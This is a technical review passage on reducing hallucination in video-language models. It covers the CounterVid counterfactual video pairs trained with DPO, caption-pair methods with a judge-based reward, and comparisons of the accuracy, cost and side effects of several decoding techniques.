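Training can discourage a model from guessing an action from its setting if the right and wrong examples share the same setting. Real footage rarely contains such pairs, so Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues generated them in *CounterVid* (2026). They started with a frame from a real video and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 propose several actions that could plausibly follow, such as tipping a bowl and spilling the popcorn. For each action, an image editor produced a frame showing the result, and a video generator created a three-second clip connecting the two frames.

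All the clips from one starting frame have the same objects and surroundings, so a model can tell them apart only by the action. Poppi and colleagues also joined clips in different orders to create examples about sequence. Altogether they made 26,167 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse option.

They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that raises the probability of the better option relative to the worse one. It measures how far training has changed the probability of answer $A$ to question $Q$ about video $V$:

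$$r(V,A)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid V,Q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid V,Q)}$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original. The training loss, which the model learns to minimize, has two parts:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[r(V,A^+)-r(V,A^-)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta[r(V^+,A)-r(V^-,A)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The first part compares a true and a false answer about the same video. The second compares the same answer when paired with the right video and with the wrong one. If a model ignores the video, the answer is equally likely in both cases, so the second part directly trains it to use the images. Seventy percent of the pairs are of the second kind.

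The table compares the untrained models with models trained only on pairs of answers and models trained on both kinds of pair. The first three columns are from CounterVid's own test, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Own test, average | Naming the action freely | Giving the order freely | EventHallusion | VidHalluc, order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 57.8 | 55.1 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 82.7 |
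| | Answer pairs | 63.9 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
| | Both kinds | 66.2 | 56.3 | 72.2 | 72.5 | 90.5 |
| InternVL3-9B | None | 53.8 | 49.9 | 66.3 | 64.6 | 39.3 |
| | Answer pairs | 72.0 | 62.2 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 83.5 |
| | Both kinds | 74.0 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 88.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the answer pairs. Adding the video pairs raised the average on CounterVid's own test by about 2 points, with larger gains on order. It made almost no difference on EventHallusion. For the larger InternVL3-14B, the video pairs added only 0.6 points to the CounterVid average.

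InternVL3 gained 8 to 13 points on free answers, which matter most for describing videos, but Qwen2.5-VL gained only 1 to 2. Most of Qwen2.5-VL's improvement was therefore on questions with a fixed answer format. Even the free answers are short replies to questions such as "What action is shown?", which give a model little opportunity to invent other objects or actions.

Close matching seems important. Poppi and colleagues compared their approach with PaMi-VDPO, which makes the wrong videos by cropping frames or shuffling their order. PaMi-VDPO lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on the CounterVid test from 57.8% to 47.5%.

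Reviewers checked 300 examples and judged 87.8% of the labels correct, 5.4% wrong and the rest ambiguous. The most common fault was that the generated clip did not show the intended action. A model could also learn to recognize flaws left by the video generator instead of actions, but the gains on other benchmarks make it unlikely that this fully explains the improvement.

#### Pairs of captions

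It is easier to keep the real video and change only the caption. ELV-Halluc (Lu et al.) reports that training on 8,000 such pairs reduced the SAH ratio by 27.7%. This ratio estimates the share of errors that come from mixing up events. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a reduction of that size would lower the ratio from 8.8% to about 6.4%, so the effect on its total error rate would be small.

One weakness of caption pairs is that false captions written by a language model may have a recognizable style. In *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding*, Pu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a model insert an error into a caption and then correct only that error, so that the true and false versions have nearly the same wording. They also remove captions with words that reveal whether they are true or false. People who checked 400 captions agreed with 97.5% of the "true"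 labels but only 78% of the "false" ones, so some of the inserted errors are debatable or hard to see.

Pu and colleagues use the pairs to train a judge, which then helps to train another model. That model lists its observations with start and end times before it answers, and the judge estimates the probability $p_i$ that each observation fits its part of the video. The reward for $n$ observations is

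$$R=\frac{1}{\max(0.6+0.8n,\;n)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

If every observation is certainly true, a description with one observation scores 0.71, one with two scores 0.91, and one with three or more scores 1. A model therefore can't get full marks with a single safe statement, which discourages it from reducing hallucinations by writing less. However, the score doesn't encourage more than three observations.

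### Comparing costs and side effects

| Method | Extra cost | Access needed | Evidence on free descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHE | Not reported | Internal text and image features | Fewer captions with invented behaviour than under rival methods, but no untreated baseline |
| SEASON | About 40–55% more time per answer | Image encoder, attention and word scores | Selected examples, and part of one score that fell |
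| ARP-CD | About 4 to 6 times the normal time | Gradients and attention | Only within a combined score |
| SmartSight | About 2 to 3 times as many generated tokens | Attention | Fewer omissions, lower precision |
| MIHBench remedy | Little | Attention | None |
| CounterVid | About 3,000 GPU-hours to make the data, plus training | Model weights | Short answers only |

The figure for SmartSight is an estimate based on how early it stops the rejected answers. CounterVid's extra work is mostly done once, since a trained model runs as fast as before. A group that processes millions of videos might therefore prefer training, while one with a few hundred could more easily accept slower answers. Customers of a closed commercial model usually can't use any of these methods, because they don't have access to its attention, features or weights.

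The VRIPT-HAL results show most clearly how these methods affect omissions, because Sun and colleagues report precision and recall separately. They also tested TCD, a contrastive method that drops frames to make the damaged copy. With TCD, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's precision rose from 75.0% to 76.2% and its recall fell from 35.6% to 33.4%. SmartSight had the opposite effect and has the better F1, but someone who mainly wants fewer false statements might reasonably choose TCD.

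Effects on general ability vary too. SEASON changed scores on two general video tests by at most about half a point. CounterVid's training left Video-MME scores almost unchanged, but InternVL3-9B's score for matching captions to videos on TempCompass fell from 76.7% to 69.5%. Contrastive decoding can lower Video-MME scores more. Cai and colleagues found that the method proposed with MHBench, which uses a reversed copy of the video, lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 53.5% to 46.5%.

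The methods that don't involve training also seem to help larger models less. SmartSight improved F1 on VRIPT-HAL by 2.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and by 0.3 points for the 32-billion version. VCD lowered the larger version's F1 by 1.9 points and its score on Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos, from 52.1% to 45.3%. SEASON raised LLaVA-OneVision's average on VidHalluc by 5 points with 7 billion parameters and by 2 points with 72 billion. Training with CounterVid still raised InternVL3-14B, the largest model that Poppi and colleagues tried, from 56.9% to 78.0% on CounterVid's own test, but that model is much smaller than the 32-billion and 72-billion models.
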